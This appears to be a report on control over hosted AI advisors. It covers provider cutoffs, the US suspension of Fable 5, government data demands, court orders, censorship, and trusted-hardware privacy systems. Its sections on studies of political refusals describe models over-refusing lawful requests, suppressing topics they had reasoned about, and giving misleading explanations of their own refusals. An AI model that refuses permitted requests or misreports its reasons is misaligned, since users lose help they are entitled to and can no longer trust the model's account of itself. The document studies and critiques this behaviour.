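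Companies can get around a provider's country restrictions by setting up a subsidiary abroad. Anthropic responded in September 2025 with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), which bars any organization controlled by a company from an unsupported region, including through direct or indirect ownership of more than half of it. A Singapore startup that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese parent would lose access to Claude even if nobody in China used the account. Anthropic's reasons were that Chinese law can force companies to share data or help intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude for distillation, which means training their own model on another model's answers.

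A ban on foreign-controlled firms depends less on a customer's location than on the power a foreign state has over its owner. This makes the ban harder to evade, but it also excludes people because of what their parent company might be forced to do. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) called Anthropic's ban the first public move of its kind by a major US AI firm and said it could affect revenues in the hundreds of millions. The US government adopted a similar test in November 2026 for data centres that rent out advanced chips, based on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

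### Cutting off business customers

Many people use a model through another company's product, and they can lose access if the provider falls out with that company. In June 2025, days after reports that OpenAI would buy the coding tool Windsurf for about $3 billion, Anthropic withdrew nearly all the capacity it supplied to Windsurf for its Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Cognition's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025) says that Windsurf had less than a week's notice and had been willing to pay. Windsurf removed those models from its free tier, though people there could still use them by buying their own API key from Anthropic, and it discounted Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a replacement.

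The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan saying "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. The takeover fell through, and Cognition, another maker of coding tools, bought Windsurf in July. Paying users had a newer Claude model by July 16, so the cut lasted about six weeks for them. Windsurf's free users had not caused the cut and had no say in either deal.

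In August 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Crouse (2025) reports in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic had found OpenAI's engineers using its coding tool before GPT-5's launch, and said this broke its terms against building competing products. OpenAI replied that testing rival systems is standard industry practice. Anthropic agreed to keep access open for benchmarking and safety tests. This exception matters to the public because rivals are among the few outsiders with the staff and money to test a model thoroughly, but the company being tested controls their access.

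The largest dispute was over Cursor, a popular coding tool that Elon Musk's SpaceX bought for $60 billion in August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that Twitter broke its contract with OpenAI after Musk acquired it, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI gave the maximum notice under the contract, 76 days, but said it would not provide Cursor with any future models in the meantime.

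The cutoff never happened. On November 12 OpenAI extended access without setting a new date, and on December 2 it announced a deal to keep its models in the tool, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, OpenAI's strongest model line. OpenAI says the agreement strengthens protections around the use of its models and their outputs, but Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* points out that OpenAI has not described these protections or explained its change of mind. Clubic relays some guesses from TechCrunch, including that OpenAI wants the revenue before its stock market listing. Even if the safety concern was sincere, SpaceX could negotiate over it because it owned a product that OpenAI wanted its models in.

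### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. Export controls restrict the sale of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners, and they can treat giving access to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a counterpart with fewer safeguards that was available to a small group of partners working on cybersecurity.

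Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic reviewed the report and said that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, which several weaker models, including one of OpenAI's, could also do.

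The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the directive. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) cites a senior official who said that the company's reaction to the concerns had damaged the government's trust. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Outsiders cannot tell how much this dispute influenced the directive, partly because the government did not publish its evidence.

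Access returned in stages. On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, while the public still had to wait for the safer version. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day, about nineteen days after it went offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that, according to a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

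When users regained access, the product had a new safety classifier that Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, advance copies of its reports on misuse, and computing power for the government's own tests.

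Export law now lets the United States cut off other countries from AI models. In 2019, Farrell and Newman thought it could not do the same with internet companies. The National Law Review called the directive the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed AI of its own.

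The order applied to foreigners, but Americans lost access too because Anthropic didn't know its users' citizenship. Before Fable 5 returned, Axios raised the possibility that it would come back with identity checks. Applying such an order only to foreigners would mean collecting passport details from hundreds of millions of people, and the provider would then hold those details alongside their questions.

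### Limits before release

The government also asked OpenAI to limit access to models that the public had never used. On June 26 OpenAI previewed three models in its GPT-5.6 series, Sol, Terra and Luna, and gave them only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Stack cites a Bloomberg report of 20 partners. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, companies and the people who defend computer systems. It planned a general release within weeks and has since made the models public.

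The request delayed Terra as well as the strongest model. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* describes Terra as an everyday model that performs about as well as the older GPT-5.5 at half the price. GPT-5.5 was already public, so delaying Terra can have protected very little, and people kept paying the higher price in the meantime.

Withholding a model before release does less damage than recalling it later, because nobody has built anything on it yet. It is also much less visible. Developers protested when Fable 5 became unavailable, but few people will complain about an advisor they have never tried. OpenAI announced that it was acting on a government request. If it had postponed the launch without explanation, the public could not have known that the government was involved.

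### What users lost

Developers who had given Fable 5 long jobs found them frozen halfway through on June 12, according to Axios. Companies rushed to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. The effect of losing Fable 5 depended on the work. A tenant asking about a broken boiler would probably not have noticed the difference, and Opus 4.8 had scored only slightly below Fable 5 on the command-line test from the launch. But Anthropic had also publicized a job in which the payments company Stripe used Fable 5 to overhaul 50 million lines of code in a day, which would have taken its engineers more than two months by hand.

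Changing the model's name in software can take minutes, but getting the change approved may take much longer. The National Law Review advised companies to check whether a replacement met their internal policies, promises to customers, data-handling rules and any requirements of their sector. It also told them to look for tools that might still be calling the suspended models through an alias or automatic fallback, since a company with foreign staff could unintentionally break the law that way.

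The toy model of slant can also put a figure on being cut off. A user who loses the hosted advisor falls from q_host to the alternative minus the cost of switching, so her loss is

q_host − (q_alt − s) = q_host − q_alt + s

A user whom the provider cuts off loses an amount equal to the provider's room for slant, which is the most slant she would put up with before leaving. With the earlier invented values of 100, 80 and 5, both amounts are 25. The better the advisor is compared with the alternatives, the more she could lose from either slant or being cut off.

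A government can cause a larger loss than any single provider can, because it can act on several providers at once. At the end of June 2026, Fable 5 was offline and only approved partners could use GPT-5.6. If restrictions on rivals lowered q_alt from 80 to 60, the tenant's loss would rise from 25 to 45. Competition between providers, which protects users well against one company's decision, is poor protection against a state that has power over all of them.

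### Notice and appeal

Notice has varied widely, and customers have had little say in it. Cursor had 76 days because OpenAI chose to give the longest notice in its contract. Windsurf had less than a week. Fable 5's users had no notice, and Anthropic had hardly any.

Appeal has depended mostly on bargaining power. SpaceX negotiated a new agreement, and Anthropic worked with the Commerce Department and other agencies for more than two weeks until the government reversed its decision. People who used Cursor or Fable 5 could only wait or leave. By Marciniak's test, the lack of review did limited harm in June 2026, because Fable 5 was fairly easy to replace for most purposes. The harm would be greater if an advisor became much better than its rivals and people came to depend on it for medical or legal decisions.

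### The case for being able to withdraw a model

Hosted advisors have a safety advantage over downloaded models because the provider can withdraw them after release. Providers need this power because they cannot find every flaw beforehand. Anthropic says that no company can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, and it expects someone to eventually find broad ones. It relies on catching attacks quickly and shutting them down. Without the power to withdraw a model, a careful company might have to test much longer before releasing anything, or never release its strongest models to the public.

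In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts. It objected to recalling a model over one narrow flaw, arguing that the same standard would stop nearly every new release in the industry. OpenAI also asked the administration for a fixed procedure instead of case-by-case decisions.

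Whether a suspension is worth its cost can be written roughly as

p × u × H > N × c × d

Here p is the chance that someone would use the flaw to do serious harm before the provider fixed it, H is the size of that harm, and u is the share of it that the attacker could not have caused with other tools. On the other side, N is the number of users, c is each user's loss per day, and d is the number of days.

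If 100 million users each lose 10 cents a day for 19 days, the suspension costs $190 million. If the flaw carries a 1 percent chance of a $50 billion attack, the expected harm is $500 million. The suspension is then worthwhile only if u, the share of that harm it would prevent, is above 0.38. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate the disagreement in June, which was over u. Anthropic held that u was close to zero because weaker models could do the same things, in which case even an enormous H would not justify the order. If the flaw had opened up abilities that no other model had, u would have been near 1 and the suspension would have been well worth its cost.

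When good substitutes exist, users lose little from a recall because they can switch to another model, but the recall is also pointless because attackers can switch too. A recall matters most when the model is far ahead of the others, which is also when ordinary users lose the most.

Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a way to judge these cases. They would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it needs and how easily others could find it. The first measure is close to u, and on Anthropic's account the June technique would score very low on it. The weakness is that the companies writing the scale are the ones whose products a government might recall. Amazon, at least, has reported such a flaw, the one its researchers found in Fable 5.

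Nobody is likely to know u on the day a report arrives, which is the best argument for letting a government act before the evidence is complete. But a suspension costs more each day it lasts. With the same invented numbers, a two-day suspension costs $20 million and is worth it if u is above 0.04. A short emergency power that lapses unless the government shows its evidence to an independent reviewer is therefore much easier to defend than one that lasts until the company and the officials agree.

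## Court orders and government demands on providers

Governments that leave an advisor running can still demand that its provider reveal what someone asked or change the answers everyone gets. Police and courts already regularly demand chat records under laws that predate chatbots. Governments have less experience controlling answers, and that control is harder for outsiders to detect.

### Subpoenas, warrants and emergencies

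In the United States, the legal document that police need depends on what they want to see. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires at least a subpoena for account details such as a name, email address or payment record. A subpoena is a formal demand that investigators can often issue without a judge's approval. OpenAI requires a search warrant or its equivalent for chats. A judge signs a warrant only if sworn evidence shows probable cause to believe the search will find evidence of a crime.

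In an emergency that threatens someone with death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without either document. Police who need time to get a warrant can ask the company to preserve an account's data for 90 days, and can extend the request once. If the tenant deleted a chat after such a request arrived, OpenAI would still have a copy. OpenAI promises to tell users before it discloses their data, unless notice would be illegal, dangerous or counterproductive.

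European users deal with OpenAI's Irish company, which requires an order authorized by an Irish judge. Police in other countries generally have to reach that company through diplomatic channels. OpenAI's American company sometimes accepts foreign legal demands directly, if that is consistent with US law and international human rights norms.

These are company policies, and American courts have not settled whether the law also protects chats. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* calls it an open question whether the Fourth Amendment, which limits government searches, covers them. Prosecutors can invoke the third-party doctrine, under which people lose some constitutional privacy in information they give to a company.

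Riana Pfefferkorn, a legal scholar at Stanford, argues in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (2026) that the federal Stored Communications Act already requires the government to get a warrant for users' AI chats. She points out that courts have treated website visits as electronic communications for more than 20 years, even though a computer is at the other end. Federal agents cited the Act when they sought a warrant for ChatGPT data, though she concedes that they may have just copied a template. The FBI also used a warrant to get a suspect's Grok prompts from xAI, whose own policy is looser and mentions subpoenas as well as warrants.

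The Supreme Court's June 2026 decision in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about phone location data, may help users. According to Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026), the decision weakens the argument that people give up their privacy by typing into a company's system, although it never mentions AI. Before the ruling, Pfefferkorn predicted that lower courts would keep arguing over how it applied to chatbots.

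### Searching for whoever typed a prompt

In a reverse request, investigators give a provider some text and ask who typed it, instead of asking for the data of a suspect they have already named. *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) analyses the first publicly known case. An undercover agent from US Homeland Security Investigations had been chatting with the administrator of dark-web sites that carried child sexual abuse material. The administrator mentioned that he used ChatGPT and shared some of his prompts and its replies. Investigators then got a warrant for data on the account behind them, including its other conversations and payment data. OpenAI sent a spreadsheet, and police have since arrested a suspect.

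Pfefferkorn considers this warrant properly narrow, because only one account was likely to match. Because a model's wording varies, a long reply identifies a conversation much more precisely than a short question does. A broader request could expose many people. The expected number of matches is

matches = N × r

where N is the number of users and r is the share of them who typed the text. If one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had typed a particular phrase, a request for that phrase would return 1,200 people, nearly all of them probably innocent. Pfefferkorn's example from web search is a warrant for everyone who looked up a street address, which could catch an arsonist along with party guests and a pizza courier.

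Google's experience suggests that such requests can spread quickly. After it began complying with geofence warrants, which are used to identify everyone who was near a place at a given time, they grew to more than a quarter of the warrants it received in the United States. Google eventually changed how it stored location data so that it could no longer comply with them. OpenAI's policy requires requests to unambiguously identify the accounts they concern, which should rule out a search for everyone who typed a phrase. Pfefferkorn asks whether OpenAI would follow that policy, and whether it would fight a warrant aimed at people who had asked about protests, abortion or their immigration status.

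A provider limits what these requests can obtain mainly by deciding what to keep, according to Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group. In a discussion that *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) summarizes, he said that governments can get only what a company has collected, kept and stored in a form it can link to a user. He also warned that AI agents may have access to screenshots and login credentials.

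### How often governments ask

OpenAI publishes counts of the government requests it receives. Non-content requests are for account details, and content requests are for the model's answers and what users typed or uploaded.

| Half-year | Non-content requests | Content requests | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

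The total rose about elevenfold in a year and a half, from 71 to 794, much faster than ChatGPT's audience grew. It is still small for a service with more than a billion users. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* for late 2025 shows that the company disclosed data in 62 of the 75 content cases, 146 of the 224 non-content cases and only one of the ten emergency cases. The 62 content disclosures covered 84 accounts, each of which may hold years of conversations.

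The table leaves out several ways in which chats reach governments and courts:

- **National security demands.** US law allows companies to report these only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported between 0 and 249 for the second half of 2025, so it may have received none or more than three times as many as its content requests.
- **Civil lawsuits.** OpenAI's policy for government requests does not cover private litigants.
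- **Referrals that OpenAI makes to the police on its own initiative.**
- **Chats that police find on a suspect's own computer or phone.**
- **Demands on other companies.** A bank that builds its own app on OpenAI's model may hold records of the chats and receive its own warrants.

Anthropic receives far fewer requests than OpenAI. Its *Government Requests Report* for the second half of 2025 lists two content requests, covering eight accounts, and Anthropic provided data for both. It provided data for seven of 20 non-content requests, a lower rate than OpenAI's, but the sample is too small to show that Anthropic resists more. It also received seven requests only to preserve data. Some demands are missing from its count because Anthropic encourages agencies to approach its customers directly where possible. It reports national security demands after a one-year delay, and for 2024 it gave a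 range of 0 to 99.

Prosecutors use chats in many kinds of cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* mentions arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. The charging documents in one arson case, connected to the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, described the defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT.

### The New York Times orders

A private lawsuit has affected more ChatGPT conversations than any publicly known warrant. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023, and other publishers' cases later joined it in federal court in Manhattan. People often confuse the court's two orders about users' chats.

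In the earlier order, from May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang told OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have erased, because the publishers feared it was deleting evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order did not give the publishers those chats, but it overrode OpenAI's usual 30-day limit on keeping deleted conversations. Business customers with zero-retention agreements were unaffected, because there was nothing to preserve. OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted chats ended in September 2025, though it still had to keep those it had already preserved.

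In the later order, issued in November 2025, Wang required OpenAI to give the publishers' lawyers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI had suggested a sample of that size when the publishers wanted 120 million, but it then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the relevant chats, arguing that more than 99.99 percent of the sample had nothing to do with the case. Wang declined to reconsider, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her order in January 2026. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it did not consist of the chats saved under the preservation order.

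The publishers had a fair reason to see ordinary chats, because they needed to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their work and a sample chosen by OpenAI's own search terms could have hidden the answer. But the people who wrote the chats were not parties to the case and could do little to object. Removing names does not always hide who someone is.

### Chats with an advisor are not chats with a lawyer

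Someone facing a lawsuit may ask an AI advisor questions she would otherwise ask a lawyer. In American law, attorney-client privilege protects conversations with a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit. In February 2026, a federal judge in New York ruled that neither protected a criminal defendant's exchanges with Claude.

HSF Kramer's *New York Court Finds That Client Chats With Claude Are Not Privileged* (2026) says that Bradley Heppner wrote the chats after receiving a grand jury subpoena. The FBI found about 31 documents recording them when it searched his home, so they did not come from Anthropic. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) gave written reasons for his earlier bench ruling that the documents were not privileged. Debevoise's *Judge Rakoff Issues Written Opinion that AI-Generated Documents Are Not Protected* (2026) reports that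 the judge accepted much of the defence's account. Heppner had been preparing for his case, had included information from his lawyers, and later gave them the documents. But Claude is not a lawyer, and Heppner's lawyers had not directed him to use it.

Anthropic's privacy policy also counted against him, because it allows the company to disclose data to third parties, including the government. A user can lose a legal protection because of terms that the provider wrote for its own purposes and the user probably never read. Anyone relying on the ruling would have to ask whether a stricter policy, or a service whose provider could not read the chats, would have changed the outcome.

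Mondaq's *Can the Government Seize Your AI Prompts?* reports a contrary decision from the same day. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan held that a plaintiff's ChatGPT prompts were protected work product, so she did not have to give them to her opponent. Unlike the other case, *Warner* was a civil dispute in which the plaintiff represented herself. Work-product protection also generally survives disclosure to an outsider who isn't the opponent, whereas attorney-client privilege usually doesn't. A tenant who represents herself against her landlord looks more like the Michigan plaintiff, but neither ruling binds other courts.

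Roth and Wexler (2026), in *AI Privilege and the Legal Services Crisis*, note that people without lawyers increasingly use chatbots for legal research and advice, while the government argues that no privilege applies. People who can pay a lawyer automatically get confidential advice. In June 2026 another Manhattan judge refused to block a warrant to OpenAI for the ChatGPT records of a man accused of securities fraud. Suarez and Mieczkowski report that the judge declined to decide whether the search would capture privileged defence material.

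### Rules about what an advisor may say

Governments can also try to control chatbots' answers. China does this with standing rules for all chatbots offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in effect since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and to keep out content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability. Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

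A technical standard from early 2024 set test thresholds for these duties. A model must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of permitted ones. The permitted set includes questions about China's political system and history. Because a model can fail by answering too freely or by refusing too often, providers have a reason to prefer vague answers.

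Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, looked for such answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before replying. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored, and asked the model in Chinese to comment on each through DeepSeek's own service for developers. They then compared the reasoning with the answer:

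relevance score = 100 × (topic words in the answer ÷ topic words in the reasoning)

A score of zero means that the model considered the topic in its reasoning but left every topic word out of its reply. This happened for 72 topics, which the researchers report as 11.1 percent of valid responses. Only 12 topics produced an error or a blank reply, so counting only refusals would have missed most of the suppression. The omitted topics mostly involved criticism of the government and calls for collective action.

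The method can miss a subject that an answer discusses in other words, and the comparison group had only 20 harmless topics. None of those scored zero, but even if 11 percent of harmless topics did, a sample of 20 would contain no zeros about one time in ten. A different comparison supports the finding. When the researchers gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and asked it to write the answer, many of V3's answers included words such as "transparency", "fact" and "government" that were missing from R1's.

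Turkey, by contrast, has acted against particular answers. In July 2025, the same week that Grok praised Hitler, it produced insults against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in replies on X. Insulting the president is a crime in Turkey, punishable by up to four years in prison. A court in Ankara ordered a block on some of Grok's content, and the telecommunications regulator enforced it. A block like this is public and applies only within the country, and a court can reverse it. xAI could also avoid future blocks by training Grok to say less about Erdoğan, but users in other countries would then lose those answers too, without an order that anyone could challenge.

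The US government has used its spending to influence AI providers. A July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. A supplier can largely satisfy the neutrality rule by disclosing the instructions it gives the model, but officials still have to decide what counts as ideological. A provider that wants federal contracts may adjust its public model too, because maintaining two versions costs more.

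The Federal Trade Commission may go further. *Chilling Political Dissent* (Calvert, 2026) describes the agency's July 2026 proposal to address companies that secretly train models to give "ideologically motivated distortions in a response to a factual question". The proposal would cover advisors sold to the public. Calvert calls the premise speculative, but users would benefit from a rule against hidden slant if regulators applied it evenly. Applying it only to slants they disliked would give regulators another way to control answers.

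### Refusing to criticize foreign rulers

In July 2026, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, reported that Western models also write less about some governments than about others. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Board tested ten models from six companies on five places that enforce laws against criticizing the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). It asked each model for a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in each place, and repeated every request five times.

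The models refused 14 percent of the requests about the permissive places and 34 percent of those about the restrictive ones. The Board sent its questions in English from Australia to servers mainly in the United States, so no user in the test was subject to the restrictive laws.

| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
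| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping. When it refused, it sometimes claimed it would not write such material about any political leader. Gemini 3 Pro told the Australian tester it could not break Thailand's laws against insulting the king. Users could easily mistake these statements for company policy, but the Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable.

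Models refused requests for opinions 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries. When they answered, they were more likely to advise supporting permissive governments and more likely to advise against protesting restrictive ones. They usually cited the danger to protesters, which can be a sound reason for someone in Riyadh but is much less so for someone in Brisbane.

The study covers only ten places. The Board tested the models through cloud services with the extra safety filters off, so consumer apps may behave differently. Several of the models were no longer their makers' latest when the report appeared.

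Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, published a more controlled test in September. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government, so that the same petition might be in Beijing, in Washington or in an invented town. Four Chinese and four American models gave these refusal rates:

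| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese models refused requests to organize people more often than requests to criticize. They refused 24 percent of requests to express support for the government, but 54 percent of requests to mobilize people in its favour. Earlier researchers found a similar pattern in the censorship of Chinese social media, which often left criticism up but removed calls to gather. The models were less selective than those censors, since they also refused 42 percent of requests that criticized a government without organizing anyone.

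The form of the censorship varied by language. In Chinese, 23 percent of the models' political answers avoided the request without refusing it, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 percent in English. A test that counted only English refusals would have underestimated how often Chinese users get no help.

### Orders, caution or training data

Neither study shows that a government ordered any particular refusal. China's rules make an official cause plausible for Chinese models, but Liu and colleagues could not distinguish it from other causes. Their broad comparison of Chinese and American models was also inconclusive. The gap in refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests, but a difference that large could easily have arisen by chance, and it disappeared when they left out two American models.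 Their stronger evidence comes from changing only the country in a request.

One alternative is that companies are too cautious. A developer that fears a penalty for one forbidden answer, and loses almost nothing by refusing unnecessarily, will block too much. Liu and colleagues found some support for this when they asked the Chinese models to label requests instead of fulfilling them. Three of the four models never refused to label, and they correctly identified criticism that involved no organizing 95 percent of the time, so the broad refusals did not come from a failure to understand the request.

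Safety training could produce a similar pattern without any political motive. Developers train models not to help people endanger themselves, and protest is more dangerous in Thailand than in Chile. In the Oversight Board's test, nearly all the models that refused anything refused flyers more often than poems. This fits the explanation, because flyers are meant for use in the street.

Training data is another possible cause. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which American university researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it replied that people generally don't consider it one, and in Chinese that the answer depends on how you define democracy. The researchers attribute such differences to text that governments have shaped, and found no evidence that any government had deliberately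 tried to influence chatbots. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which Western models avoided topics banned in China when asked in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, but not in traditional ones. A general rule against those topics would probably have applied to both scripts.

A study by Noels and colleagues suggests that the developer's country also matters. They asked 14 models from Western countries, China and Russia to describe 2,371 political figures in up to six languages, and found that refusals and omissions mostly concerned people from the provider's own country or region. They counted a fact as omitted if most other models mentioned it, so they could not detect facts that nearly every model left out.

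Local law does not explain every refusal. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject from its training data or its developer's instructions. The Board's table of these results seems to mislabel several other models, whose averages don't match the rest of the report, but the Claude Sonnet 4 figures are consistent with it.

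The remedy for a restricted answer depends on what caused the restriction. A company can publish a government order, contest it in court or limit its effect to one country. OpenAI says in its policy that it weighs the legal basis and the effect on users' human rights before it restricts content at a government's request. The Oversight Board wants companies to also disclose how they respond to official pressure on their models' answers, and to tell users which country's law led to a refusal. But a provider can tell users this only if it knows that a law or a request influenced the answer. If its model picked up the restriction from training text, the provider would have to find it by testing, for example by asking the model for the same flyer about a dozen governments before each release.

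## Hosted advisors whose provider cannot read the questions

Several companies now run AI services that should leave them with no readable chats to hand over to a court or the police. The model needs plain text, so these services run it on trusted hardware, meaning processors that can hide a running program and its data from the machine's owner. A user's question still travels to the provider's servers, and a model answers it there, but the provider's staff should have no way to read it.

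### One question inside trusted hardware

Meta uses this method for AI features in WhatsApp. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical guide that the company last updated in October 2026, describes a process that in simplified form has six steps:

1. When the server starts, its processor computes a hash of the software in the protected area. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
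2. The tenant's phone sends the server a random number that it has never used before.
3. The protected software creates a new pair of keys. It shares the public key and keeps the private one inside the hardware.
4. The processor signs a statement, using a key derived from a secret that the manufacturer built into the chip.
5. The phone checks the statement. If everything matches, it opens an encrypted connection that only the protected software can read.
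6. The model answers, the reply goes back encrypted, and the software keeps no copy of either.

The signed statement is called a remote attestation. In outline,

attestation = Sign_chip( H(software), H(public key), random number )

where H is the hash. The signature must lead back to the chip maker's root key, which WhatsApp stores in the app, because otherwise anyone could imitate the hardware on an ordinary computer. The software's hash must appear in a public log kept by another company, Cloudflare, since a genuine chip would also sign a correct statement about software that copied every chat. The public key must match the one in the attestation, or a spy could pass along a real attestation with his own key. Checking the random number stops anyone from reusing an old attestation.

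Large models run on graphics chips (GPUs), so the protected software puts the GPU through a similar check and encrypts the data that passes between them. In a paper on the technique, Anthropic distinguishes between the model's owner, the person asking the question, and the company running the machines. With a hosted advisor, the model's owner often runs the machines too, so the tenant needs evidence from someone else, such as the chip maker.

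### Hiding who asked

An insider who had broken into one protected server would want to send a particular person's questions there. Apple and Meta make this difficult by separating requests from users' identities. The phone first obtains an anonymous token proving that it belongs to a genuine user, then sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company. The relay receives the phone's internet address but cannot read the request. The provider's gateway receives a valid token but no address, so it chooses a server without identifying the user.

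This protects individuals better than it protects the public as a whole. If attackers control k of n servers and the gateway spreads requests at random, the chance that at least one of a user's m questions reaches them is

1 − (1 − k/n)^m

With 10 compromised servers out of 10,000, a single question has a 0.1 percent chance of landing on one. Over 1,000 questions, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. The attackers would see many questions, but they could not choose whose, and they would often not know who had written them unless the text identified someone, as it might if a tenant pasted in a letter from her landlord. Some of Meta's features also send traffic directly once the gateway has chosen a server, which can show Meta the user's internet address.

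### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone to handle by itself. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* sets five requirements:

- The system uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterwards.
- Technical limits enforce the guarantees, so they do not depend on staff following rules.
- No administrator can get around the protections, even during an outage.
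- An attacker cannot target a chosen user without attacking the whole system.
- Outside researchers can verify the promises, and can verify that Apple runs the same software they inspected.

To meet them, Apple left out tools that data-centre staff normally rely on, including remote login and general-purpose logging. Each server encrypts its stored data with random keys that it loses at every restart. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks when the server arrives at the data centre.

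Apple's public log is the part outsiders can use most directly. The company adds the fingerprint of every production release, and nobody can later remove an entry without being detected. A user's device will not send a request to a server unless the server's attested software is in the log. Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days. Its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* offers tools for listing releases, checking the log and running a release on a researcher's own machine, and Apple pays for reports of flaws. But Apple publishes only some of the source code, so researchers must work mainly from the compiled program, which takes much longer to understand.

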